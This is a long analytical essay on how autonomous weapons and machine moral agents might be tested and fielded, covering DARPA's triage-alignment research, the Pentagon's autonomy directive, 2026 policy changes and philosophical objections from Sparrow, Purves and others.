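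The record of driverless taxis is good evidence that staged release can work and that outsiders can check the results, but it is poor evidence that a machine can reason morally or would make a defensible choice when two people's interests conflict. A taxi that brakes for a child does what its designers want without weighing any reasons, so it need only be what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent.

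### Battlefield triage as a middle step

A machine that helps military medics choose whom to treat would face such conflicts in a military setting without attacking anyone. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a research programme on this. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the programme of that name aims to find out whether people delegate high-stakes decisions more readily to a machine that shares their priorities. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) set out a plan to study triage first in small military units and then in mass-casualty events.

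*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Researchers often base trust on technical performance, such as the error rate, but the ITM programme concentrates on human characteristics that an algorithm might copy, such as risk tolerance or a tendency to follow rules.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* how their team on the programme matched machines to people. Participants answered personality questionnaires and made difficult triage choices. Some choices tested "volume of life", the priority someone gives to saving as many people as possible. A medic who scores high on it might treat several moderately injured soldiers before one critically wounded soldier. Other choices tested "quality of life", a preference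 for patients likely to function well afterwards.

The team turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how often the person leans each way and how consistently. A partner team built two kinds of machine with different priorities. One was a language model steered by prompts and selected cases, and the other looked up earlier triage decisions and adapted them. The researchers then compared the person's distribution, P, with the machine's, Q, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

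JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here D(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. It measures how far P is from M, the midpoint between person and machine. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, one if they have nothing in common. In a simplified case with two options, a medic picks the one that saves more lives 80% of the time. A machine that picks it 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.03 from the medic, and a machine that picks it 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28.

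Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes another contractor's method for steering a machine's choices. A language model rates how strongly each available action expresses an attribute, and the program uses simple arithmetic to pick the action rated closest to a target. If a medic's target for saving the most lives is 0.8 and the options are rated 0.9 and 0.3, the program picks the one rated 0.9. This design is easier to inspect than a model that chooses directly, though the ratings still come from a language model.

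To test whether alignment affects trust, Cohn and colleagues showed participants the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, without saying which were machines. Participants rated their trust in each one and said whether they would delegate to it. In the first structured experiment, with 32 people including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes tested, volume of life and quality of life. The team then shortened the scenarios, added a score for the severity of each injury and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. In the next study, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for volume of life. It did so for quality of life only after the researchers changed how they scored that attribute and recalculated the results.

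The evidence is promising for one attribute and weak for the other. Rescoring may well have corrected a real flaw, but trying a second method after the first has failed makes a positive result by chance more likely. Fixing the new method in advance and repeating the study with new participants would address this. Kitware says its aligned systems earned higher trust ratings than unaligned ones, but gives no figures. The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. It aims for people to prefer the aligned machine 85% of the time, up from 60%, and is meant to prepare for delegation with no human supervising each decision.

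British researchers have also tried the approach. In October 2025 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested it on military medics, first at a desktop and then in virtual reality, and told them only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, lists the four attributes studied but gives no results. The attributes were quantity of life, quality of life, "merit focus" (for instance, whether a medic treats an attacker or the victim first) and "affiliation focus" (whether a medic favours someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable).

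These last two attributes expose the main weakness of this kind of trial as moral validation. Additional Protocol I allows no distinction among the wounded except on medical grounds. A machine that copied a medic who puts comrades first would score well on alignment, and like-minded medics might gladly delegate to it, but it would break the law of war. The programme studies when people will hand over a decision, which a commander needs to know, but a validator would have to add a separate test of whether they should.

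Triage could still be a useful middle step if developers added that test. Observers could compare the machine's choices with the law and with the patients' eventual outcomes, while a medic kept the final say. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* shows how developers might prepare for this. It describes a drone that would help medics assess casualties. The drone's developers considered commanders, casualties and affected civilians as well as the medics who would operate it. They do not intend to deploy the present version.

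### Borrowing civilian norms

Galliott and colleagues would connect civilian and military work through shared standards. They compare codes from technology companies, professional bodies and governments, and derive 11 principles for military AI. The principles include explainable decisions, human accountability, protection against biased data and independent certification, preferably under an international body.

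Some safety measures for military systems have close civilian models. When Australia's armed forces fly remotely piloted aircraft in Australian airspace, they defer to the civil aviation authority on safety. Civilian roboticists design machines to "fail gracefully", and Galliott and colleagues want weapons that shut themselves down when they detect a fault. They think this may matter more than trying to prevent every failure.

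They also favour a modest ethical weapon, which they call "minimally just AI". A person orders the attack, and the machine can cancel it if it detects surrendering troops or a protected symbol such as the red cross. Civilian trials would suit this design better than a sentry that chooses its own targets. Engineers could test in peacetime whether the machine recognises raised hands or an ambulance, thousands of times and in all weathers. Its typical mistake would be to stop a lawful attack, which could lead to soldiers' deaths but would not add a wrongful attack.

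Shared principles still cannot replace a trial. A taxi and a gun can both be required to be "safe and reliable", but a taxi company's success in meeting that requirement is no evidence that the gun meets it. Galliott and colleagues accept that their principles are necessary but not sufficient, and that each scenario needs its own guidance. They also maintain that democratic armies already test new technology at least as stringently and transparently as civilian industry does. If so, a civilian stage would add less. But Howard concedes that some weapons reviews are perfunctory, and no army publishes a record for its autonomous weapons comparable to the crash record of driverless taxis.

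### Consent and unearned trust

One objection to a civilian stage is that it would make civilians test subjects for weapons. A patient might welcome a triage system that shortens the queue but be appalled to learn that its errors were helping to develop a machine sentry. People do care about military uses of technology. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone footage, after its employees protested. Developers may not foresee the military use either. Galliott and colleagues quote research by Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri, who found that many civilian developers are badly placed to judge how a system for humanitarian emergencies might work in a conflict zone.

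Civilian systems also affect more people who have not consented than the hospital example suggests. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it has not agreed to the risk. The best defence of exposing pedestrians to that risk is that they benefit. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where it would have expected 93 from human drivers. This defence works only when the machine is worth having for its civilian purpose, so it would not justify putting a mediocre triage system in a hospital because an army wanted the data.

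A fair civilian stage would have to be justified on civilian grounds alone. The developers would have to disclose any military purpose at the start, and ask for consent again if one emerged later. Patients should be able to keep their records out of weapons research without losing their treatment. The deception in the British trial was defensible because the casualties were simulated and the researchers told the medics the truth afterwards, but a hospital could not deceive real patients that way. These conditions would reduce the available data, and some people would still refuse on principle to contribute to any weapon.

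The other objection is that a good civilian record would give a weapon an unearned reputation. A manufacturer could advertise millions of safe decisions in hospitals, and a minister under pressure to buy might not ask how many involved an attacker. Galliott and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger with ethical principles, which can become "ethics washing" if nobody enforces them. They propose oversight by independent experts, but note that such bodies usually work in secret and publish heavily redacted reports. This secrecy would remove the public scrutiny that makes civilian evidence attractive.

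A better safeguard is to limit in advance what a civilian pass can justify. Failure would count heavily against military use, so a machine that keeps mistaking panicking parents for attackers at a hospital entrance would not be allowed to guard a military gate. A pass would only qualify the machine for the next round of tests, since good behaviour in peacetime may not carry over to war. The certificate should name the software version, the sensors, the setting and the kinds of decision that testers examined, and lapse if the manufacturer changes any of them. Adding a gun would change the kinds of decision the sentry makes, so it would begin its first military trial without permission to fire.

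## The case for testing in military conditions and fielding in steps

Many military planners would skip the hospital and start with that military trial, because hospital visitors may be in a hurry but aren't trying to beat the machine. They would first test the sentry on a training range with soldiers playing the bombers, then give it very little authority at a real gate and extend that authority as its record improved.

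Soldiers who spend a week attacking an automated sentry in an exercise can find out how slowly a car must go to escape its notice, or what kind of load confuses its cameras. But soldiers playing bombers know that nobody will die, and no army could ethically ask a frightened family to drive at a loaded gun. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, consider it impossible to replicate the conditions of war fully before deployment. Some evidence can therefore come only from real use, which is a reason to keep the first uses small.

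The planners also argue that waiting carries risks. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, make this case in *Defining Autonomy*. They want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, in their own exercises, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write. They also want machines to take over dangerous work from people. After an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. A spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force similarly rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

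It is less clear how far ahead Russia is. Bondar and Mande write that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself.

The harm done by delay depends on how good the machine is. In the invented trial described earlier, unaided guards fired on eight of every 100 harmless cars and the sentry on five. At a gate where 990 harmless cars a year approach too fast, postponing that sentry for a year would mean about 30 more wrongful shootings. But if the sentry fired on 12 in 100 in real weather and against a real enemy, fielding it a year too early would mean about 40 more. An army cannot know whether waiting would do more harm than fielding the sentry until it has tested it, so the possible harm from delay is a reason to test quickly but a poor reason to test less.

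### Can the commander supply the moral judgement?

The planners' other argument is that a machine with limited moral abilities can still be safe if its operating envelope is narrow enough. The philosopher Susanne Burri (not Thomas Burri, who studied civilian developers) defended a version of this in 2018, in reply to the objection that nobody can reduce morality to rules for a machine to follow. In the reply, quoted in Arandjelović's *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, Burri holds that autonomous weapons need not be "morally sophisticated deliberators" as long as a conscientious commander uses them only where the weapons can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. A condition is sufficient if its presence establishes that killing is permissible without any further weighing of reasons.

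For a ship's gun on the open sea, the radar signature of an incoming missile may be enough to settle whether to fire. A car speeding towards a checkpoint is not enough, because some of these cars carry fleeing families. A commander who followed Burri's test would either keep the sentry away from the checkpoint or change the road so that the sentry could observe something that did settle whether to fire.

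Changing the road can make the detector's flags much more reliable. Suppose engineers build a chicane and a lit barrier 400 metres out, with clear signs and a place to pull over. Suppose also that the number of harmless cars reaching the sentry's line at speed then falls from 990 a year to 20, while all ten bombers still come. The original detector, which catches 90% of bombers and wrongly flags 5% of other drivers, would now flag nine bombers and one harmless car. A flagged car would have a 90% chance of carrying a bomb, up from about 15%, with no change to the software.

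That supports Burri, but the figure is optimistic. The harmless drivers who go through a barrier and past a warning sign are probably the most frightened, drunk or badly hurt of the original 990, and they will look more like bombers than ordinary hurried drivers do. If the detector wrongly flagged half of them, it would flag ten harmless cars along with the nine bombers. Testers would have to measure its error rate again among the drivers who still get through.

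The commander's judgement can also go out of date. If shelling starts in the next district at midnight, hundreds of families may take a road that was almost empty when the commander approved it. The ICRC reads the law as requiring whoever activates the weapon to have assessed every strike it might make until it stops, so Burri's solution works best when each activation is short. Commanders also make mistakes about the setting. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes an American strike on a girls' school in Iran, which outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility. A commander who relied on similar data would draw the wrong envelope for a sentry.

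Commanders also depend on developers to tell them where the machine fails. In Burri's view, a programmer who hides the unpredictability of a weapon's software is reckless and morally responsible for the wrongful harm that follows.

Arandjelović accepts that Burri has shown some uses to be permissible, but finds the restriction to those uses unnecessary. Like Howard, Arandjelović thinks critics ask more of machines than of soldiers, whose judgements are too inconsistent to write down as rules. But human inconsistency is not evidence that a particular machine judges well, so it gives a validator no reason to approve the machine for a wider range of uses.

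Burri's argument also makes artificial moral agents less necessary, because the better the commander chooses the setting, the less moral reasoning the machine has to do. Where everything that approaches is a missile, a gun that does no moral reasoning could perform as well as one that reasons very well. Years of faultless performance there would justify keeping the machine in that setting, but a validator could learn very little from them about how it would behave in a village.

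### Davidovic and Regan's scheme

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher, and Milton Regan, a legal scholar, have worked out how an army might gradually widen a system's operating envelope. They start from *jus ante bellum*, the part of just war theory that deals with preparing for war. They think a state may develop weapons that use machine learning only if it tests them rigorously and avoids alarming other states into fielding untested ones.

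Their scheme covers all such weapons, including software that only advises a commander, so they did not design it specifically for moral agents. But they ask for more than reliability, borrowing a distinction from Heather Roff and David Danks between trusting a system because it is predictable and trusting it because it has the right values. People trust a good colleague in an unforeseen situation because they know what the colleague cares about. Roff and Danks argue that the more a weapon learns and adapts, the harder it is for the people beside it to know its values in this way, which would make a sentry that learns harder to trust in the second sense.

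Davidovic and Regan want testing to continue from "cradle to grave", because a result from one environment may not hold in another. Someone then has to decide what counts as a new environment. A move from a valley to the coast obviously does, but it is harder to say whether the first snow of winter or an increase in tinted windscreens does.

They also want it to be modular. An algorithm that recognises objects might steer a tank in one system and help choose targets in another, and algorithms may use one another's outputs. Testers therefore have to decide whether to test a part, a combination of parts or the whole weapon with its crew. Suppose the sentry has one module to find cars, one to judge whether the driver has seen the warning and one to estimate intent. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. In thick dust,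 all three might fail together, and testing each module separately in clear air would not reveal this.

The journal article *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* draws on an American proposal to test the algorithm, the algorithm with its human users, the integrated system, and the system with real users in real scenarios. It also calls for testers to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing part of the job, such as a guard with better sensors.

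Fielding should then be gradual. The article quotes Wojton and colleagues, who recommend "graded autonomy", in which a machine takes on riskier unsupervised tasks step by step, as junior doctors do. The sentry might spend its first months recording what it would have done while guards made every decision. It could then operate the warning light, and later the barrier. After that it might recommend shots to a guard. Only much later might it fire by itself, at first during a curfew, when the road should be empty.

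The comparison with doctors is imperfect. A senior surgeon can usually take over from a junior one, but a guard has only nine seconds to intervene. A junior doctor also tends to recognise an unfamiliar case. Davidovic and Regan describe present systems as brittle, because they work badly outside the circumstances they were trained for, and warn that operators may struggle to tell when this has happened. Early steps also leave gaps in the evidence. Testers cannot learn how drivers react to a sentry's warnings while it only records. With ten bombers a year, a three-month step would include two or three, far too few to measure how often the sentry misses one.

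Each step needs clearly defined operating conditions and explanations suited to the people who use them. A guard needs a plain signal when the automated sentry's assessment is uncertain, while the commander needs to know in which conditions the sentry tends to fail. After a shooting, investigators need a record of what the sensors detected and how the software interpreted it.

Davidovic and Regan accept that testers may have to tolerate some risk of failure and concentrate on making failures harmless. Making failures harmless is difficult at a gate, where holding fire can also get people killed. Their article does not set an error rate at which a weapon may move to the next step, so two armies could both follow it and field weapons with very different error rates.

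### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States has had an official procedure of this kind since 2012. The current public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It works roughly as follows:

1. Officials check whether the directive applies. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether lethal or not. It leaves out cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.
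2. They record whether the weapon is exempt from senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding.
3. If it is not exempt, three people must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. The armed service developing the weapon tests its hardware and software, and then the whole system in realistic conditions. Lawyers separately review whether its use would be lawful.
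5. Before fielding, the senior officials decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.
6. After fielding, officials watch for changes that call for more testing. A modified weapon needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved.

The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the earlier text used the stronger word "ensure" but had no geographic limit. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It makes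 the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no figures.

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy does not prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Burri's commander would meet this requirement.

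Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that strike equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
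- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.

The argument against giving the checkpoint sentry the second exemption is stronger than the argument for it. The sentry fires because of what it concludes about the driver, and a guard with nine seconds is hardly supervising it. Its judgement of people most needs reviewing, because judging people is its purpose. An army could still seek the exemption by describing the sentry as a supervised weapon that protects a base from a sudden attack by hitting a vehicle, and Scharre lists vehicles among the objects such weapons may target.

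The limits of the first exemption are also unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that could act alone but that armed forces operate under closer human control. The Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril, reportedly waits for an operator's final decision. According to Scharre, any weapon with an autonomous mode needs the senior review, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. According to the article, it is also unclear how specific a "specific target group" must be. If an operator selects a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the drones might or might not be allowed to hunt them one by one.

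The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public learns much less. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review or would do so. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a finding that no weapon was known to have completed the senior review created by the 2012 directive. This secrecy may protect real military information, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the procedure is strict or never used. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the 2023 revision would mainly help developers, because it clarified a vague process without adding major new limits.

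### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and limits suppliers' power over systems they have sold. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation for review. A plan for computing facilities was to include a test range for national security AI if money was available.

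The definition of robustness requires a system to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside its intended operating conditions. An army that took this literally would have to test the sentry outside the conditions its commander had set, for instance on a night when refugees fill the road.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hurried revision that compressed testing. Gallego (2026) feared harm to civilians and friendly troops. He also argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces. If Gallego is right, a military that tests poorly could lose the advantage it hoped to gain by moving fast.

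Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, was less concerned. NOTUS reported that he trusted the military to put reliability first and thought the existing text could adapt to new technology. The directive does not require a human in the loop for critical decisions, although a defence official told NOTUS that one was always in the loop and that the directive maintained this. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service also calls "human out of the loop" weapons.

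The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing senior review as current. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have completed a revision without publishing it. By law, the secretary must explain any change to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, but the explanation need not be public. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest version that outsiders can check.

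Other plans have moved faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September and that a Pentagon memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability. The milestones in the report cover guidance to the forces, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

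### What Congress proposed, and who would do the testing

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year that would put the review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

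The record of near misses may be the most useful of these for a moral agent. Wrongful shootings at one gate may be too rare to reveal a pattern, but near misses might be much more common. If 30 sentries nearly fire on the same make of ambulance in a month, engineers can find the fault before anyone dies. Without a shared record, each gate's commander might see one odd event and forget it.

The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left more of the details to the department. In June the Senate bill had not reached the floor, and in the summer Liang judged that its framework faced "an uncertain path" to final passage. Both bills were still committee drafts at that point and had no legal force.

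The Senate committee wanted the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office, to make sure that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Over the same period, the CSIS researchers note, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group went from a budget of $225 million to a request of about $54 billion. Buying weapons naturally costs more than checking tests, but a smaller office would have to examine many more machines, and a requirement for rigorous testing would achieve little without the staff to carry it out.

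### A British comparison

Britain uses different words for the human role. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", from the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a Ministry of Defence policy document. Wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

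"Oversight" suggests that somebody keeps watching, whereas an American commander can arguably exercise "judgment" by choosing the road and the hours and then leaving. A British officer who did the same with the sentry might find it harder to claim compliance. But the word "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation in both countries, and neither phrase gives testers a limit on wrongful engagements. The wording matters most in the later steps of a staged scheme, when the army wants to remove the guard.

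### Why retraining undermines earlier tests

Staged fielding relies on the same machine going through every step, but engineers may retrain a machine-learning model between steps. Wood and Hamilton point out that fielded models benefit from retraining on current data from the war, but that testing a model can take longer than developing its replacement. If engineers retrain the sentry every week and a full test takes six weeks, the version that passes is six versions out of date by the time the army can use it.

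The difficulty arises because a neural network does not store what it learns about each kind of vehicle separately. Retraining that helps the sentry recognise a new type of car bomb may also change how it classifies ambulances. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. A good test result for last month's model is therefore reason for optimism about this month's, but it does not directly measure how the retrained model performs.

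Under the American rules, a weapon must be tested again after machine learning changes it. Senior officials need to approve it again only if it differs substantially from what they approved before. That is difficult to judge from an average across all decisions. If retraining alters one decision in 1,000, the change looks trivial, but it could be substantial if all the altered decisions involve ambulances.

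Wood and Hamilton doubt that reducing bureaucracy would solve this, because much of the delay comes from the technology, and some rules that seem pointless exist because of past accidents. They also say that when review is left until a weapon is ready to deploy, the approving officials fall far behind the developers, and any defect the officials find forces the company to rework every version built on it.

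Wood and Hamilton propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to review systems during development. An adviser might notice in the first month that an automated sentry has no way to recognise surrender, when fixing the problem would cost much less than it would two years later. The companies would decide whether to ask for advice, and Wood and Hamilton stress that the arrangement would add no oversight. They call it a concrete step but "no silver bullet".

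The proposal would probably produce better designs and more complete evidence. It would do less to catch a company that wanted to avoid bad news, since the company could choose not to ask. Advisers who have spent two years helping to build a weapon may also find it hard to recommend rejecting it, so they should have no vote on its approval. Somebody must still test the version that goes to the gate. Testers could freeze each candidate version, run it through all the earlier scenarios and some new ones the developers have never seen, and keep the last approved version ready in case the new one fails. Even this routine would be hard to complete in a week.

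### Steps for caution and steps for speed

People who agree on gradual fielding may want it for opposite reasons. Davidovic and Regan want steps because premature deployment can kill innocent people or escalate a crisis. Bondar and Mande want a force to gain experience quickly, though they also call for evaluation after each mission as autonomy expands. Wojton and colleagues want both caution and speed. They would hold back the functions that need more evidence, partly so that troops could get some useful functions sooner.

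Fielding in steps can serve caution or speed, and the two approaches look alike while the machine is doing well. They differ when the next step is due and the evidence is incomplete. Someone who wants caution keeps the sentry working the barrier until the results are in. If speed is the aim, the sentry is allowed to fire under close watch, on the argument that the enemy will not wait and that only use will supply the missing evidence. In the second case, the drivers on the road bear the risk of an experiment they did not agree to.

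They also disagree about how to talk about military advantage. Davidovic and Regan advise states not to claim that their systems will bring a decisive advantage, because frightened rivals may then skip their own tests. Bondar and Mande predict that the first country to build the software for coordinating autonomous forces will gain an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power. Their prediction may be right, but a planner in Moscow or Beijing who believed it would have a strong reason to cut testing short. A state that wants time to test its own systems therefore benefits when its rivals feel safe. It could begin to reassure them by publishing how it tests its systems, which would not require it to reveal how they work.

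## The case that no test can justify deployment

Testing in stages makes sense only if some result would justify letting the sentry fire by itself. Several philosophers, the ICRC and the campaigners for a treaty deny that any result could, at least for a weapon that attacks people. Four arguments support this view, and better testing could answer only some of them.

### Moral judgement and the right reasons

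In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two linked objections. One is that a machine cannot work out what is right:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war takes moral judgement.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could apply without any judgement of its own.
3. A machine can only apply such rules.
4. So a machine cannot make these decisions as a moral person would.

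Philosophers from rival traditions accept the second premise. John Stuart Mill, the utilitarian, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Kantians need judgement to describe a planned action before they can check it against a principle. Even a rule against firing on any car with a child in it would protect an attacker who brought a child along.

The third premise is weaker. The three philosophers had in mind weapons with narrow abilities, which could not hold a conversation. A language model learns largely from cases, and if moral judgement cannot be written down, people must learn much of it from cases too. Tests could help to show whether a given model has learned it. But they would have to look for moral mistakes, which Purves and colleagues separate from empirical ones, such as taking a pram for a mortar, and practical ones, such as aiming badly. A sentry could make very few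 empirical or practical mistakes and still give too little weight to a frightened family.

Their other objection applies even to a machine that always chooses correctly:

1. It matters morally that whoever decides to kill in war does so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of the act, and machines have no such attitudes.
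3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, however well it chooses.

Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who hates the enemy's ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members, but never breaks the law of war. Many people would find this soldier disturbing, and would be appalled by an army that recruited such soldiers as a policy. They also compare autonomous weapons to sociopaths, who may follow moral rules without being moved by them.

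No test of behaviour could answer this objection, because the hateful soldier and a decent one might fire at exactly the same targets. Yet Purves and colleagues think other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better in that respect than an ordinary one, although only the more sophisticated mine would choose its victims. Test results therefore still matter on their view, but the machine has to be much better than a soldier, whereas Arkin would accept one that is somewhat better.

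A critic can also ask whether the sentry is a device or an agent. If it is only a device, the reasons that count are those of the people who installed it, since nobody asks whether a missile had the right intention. If it is enough of an agent to choose, it is less obvious that it cannot respond to reasons, and the dispute becomes one about minds. Much of the force of the sociopath comparison comes from the belief that a person ought to care. Still, the people who installed the sentry never considered this particular driver. If they meant the machine to do that for them, their good intentions are not quite a substitute for that consideration.

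### Who can answer for the deaths?

Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, made the best-known argument about responsibility in 2007:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer may have warned everyone that the weapon would make choices nobody could predict. The commander did not control those choices. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it means nothing.
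4. So armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to take the blame themselves.

Testing can resolve more of this than it first seems. If an untested sentry shoots a family, its commander can say that nobody foresaw it. If trials have shown that it fires on five of every 100 harmless cars, the commander approved it knowing the risk and can be held responsible for that decision. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller base their reply to Sparrow on responsibility for the level of risk, and Burri, as noted earlier, blames the programmer who hides a weapon's unpredictability. But if 990 harmless cars pass in a year, the commander has accepted about 50 wrongful shootings without deciding to shoot any particular driver, and no trial result can change that.

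The claim that every wrongful death needs a culprit is also doubtful. A human guard who makes a reasonable mistake in nine seconds may not be to blame either, and armies still post guards. Sparrow could reply that an investigator can at least question the guard, and may discover carelessness. Purves and colleagues noticed that if nobody is to blame when the machine errs, nobody deserves praise when it shows restraint, yet this "merit gap" seems to trouble people much less.

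Governments have tried to settle the question of responsibility by declaration. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) was discussing at the start of 2026, says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals stay responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the principle but told the group that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is close to Sparrow's worry, since a treaty can hold a commander responsible for a death that the commander may have had no real chance to prevent.

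### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the dignity argument to wide attention in 2013. It can be put like this:

1. Only someone who can recognise a human life, and grasp what it means to end it, may decide to take it.
2. A machine can do neither.
3. So letting a machine make the decision wrongs the person it kills, even if the target is lawful and the machine never errs.

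Better testing cannot touch this argument, because it makes no claim about error rates. It also protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

The obvious objection is that soldiers already kill people in ways that involve no recognition at all. An artillery crew never sees the people its shells hit, and people being bombed have no chance to surrender. Amanda Sharkey, a roboticist who reviewed the argument in 2019, concluded that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity but are not unique in doing so, and advised their opponents not to rely on dignity alone. A harder objection is that if human guards would kill 20 more harmless drivers a year than the sentry, someone would have to justify those deaths to the drivers' families on the grounds that leaving the gun with a person was more respectful.

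Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* helps to show that the disagreement depends on whether the robot itself does the killing or is only a means by which soldiers kill. If the robot does the killing, an attack may lack the minimal respect that enemies owe each other as human beings. If it is only a means, whether its use shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as the treatment of the dead does. Sparrow accepts that relying on convention weakens the theoretical case, but thinks it is still enough to justify a ban. If most people regard death by machine as treatment fit for vermin, an army that uses such machines expresses contempt even if it doesn't intend to. But conventions vary and change, and surveys would be a better way to study them than weapons tests.

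### Following the law as a whole

The argument most exposed to new evidence comes from Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*. Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, starts from Arkin's own hope that machines might obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do:

1. A weapon may choose its targets only if it can follow the law of war.
2. Following that law requires global reasoning, which means reconciling many rules with one another, with their purposes and with past cases.
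3. Machines have generally been unable to do this.
4. So the technical bar for autonomous weapons is much higher than their supporters suppose.

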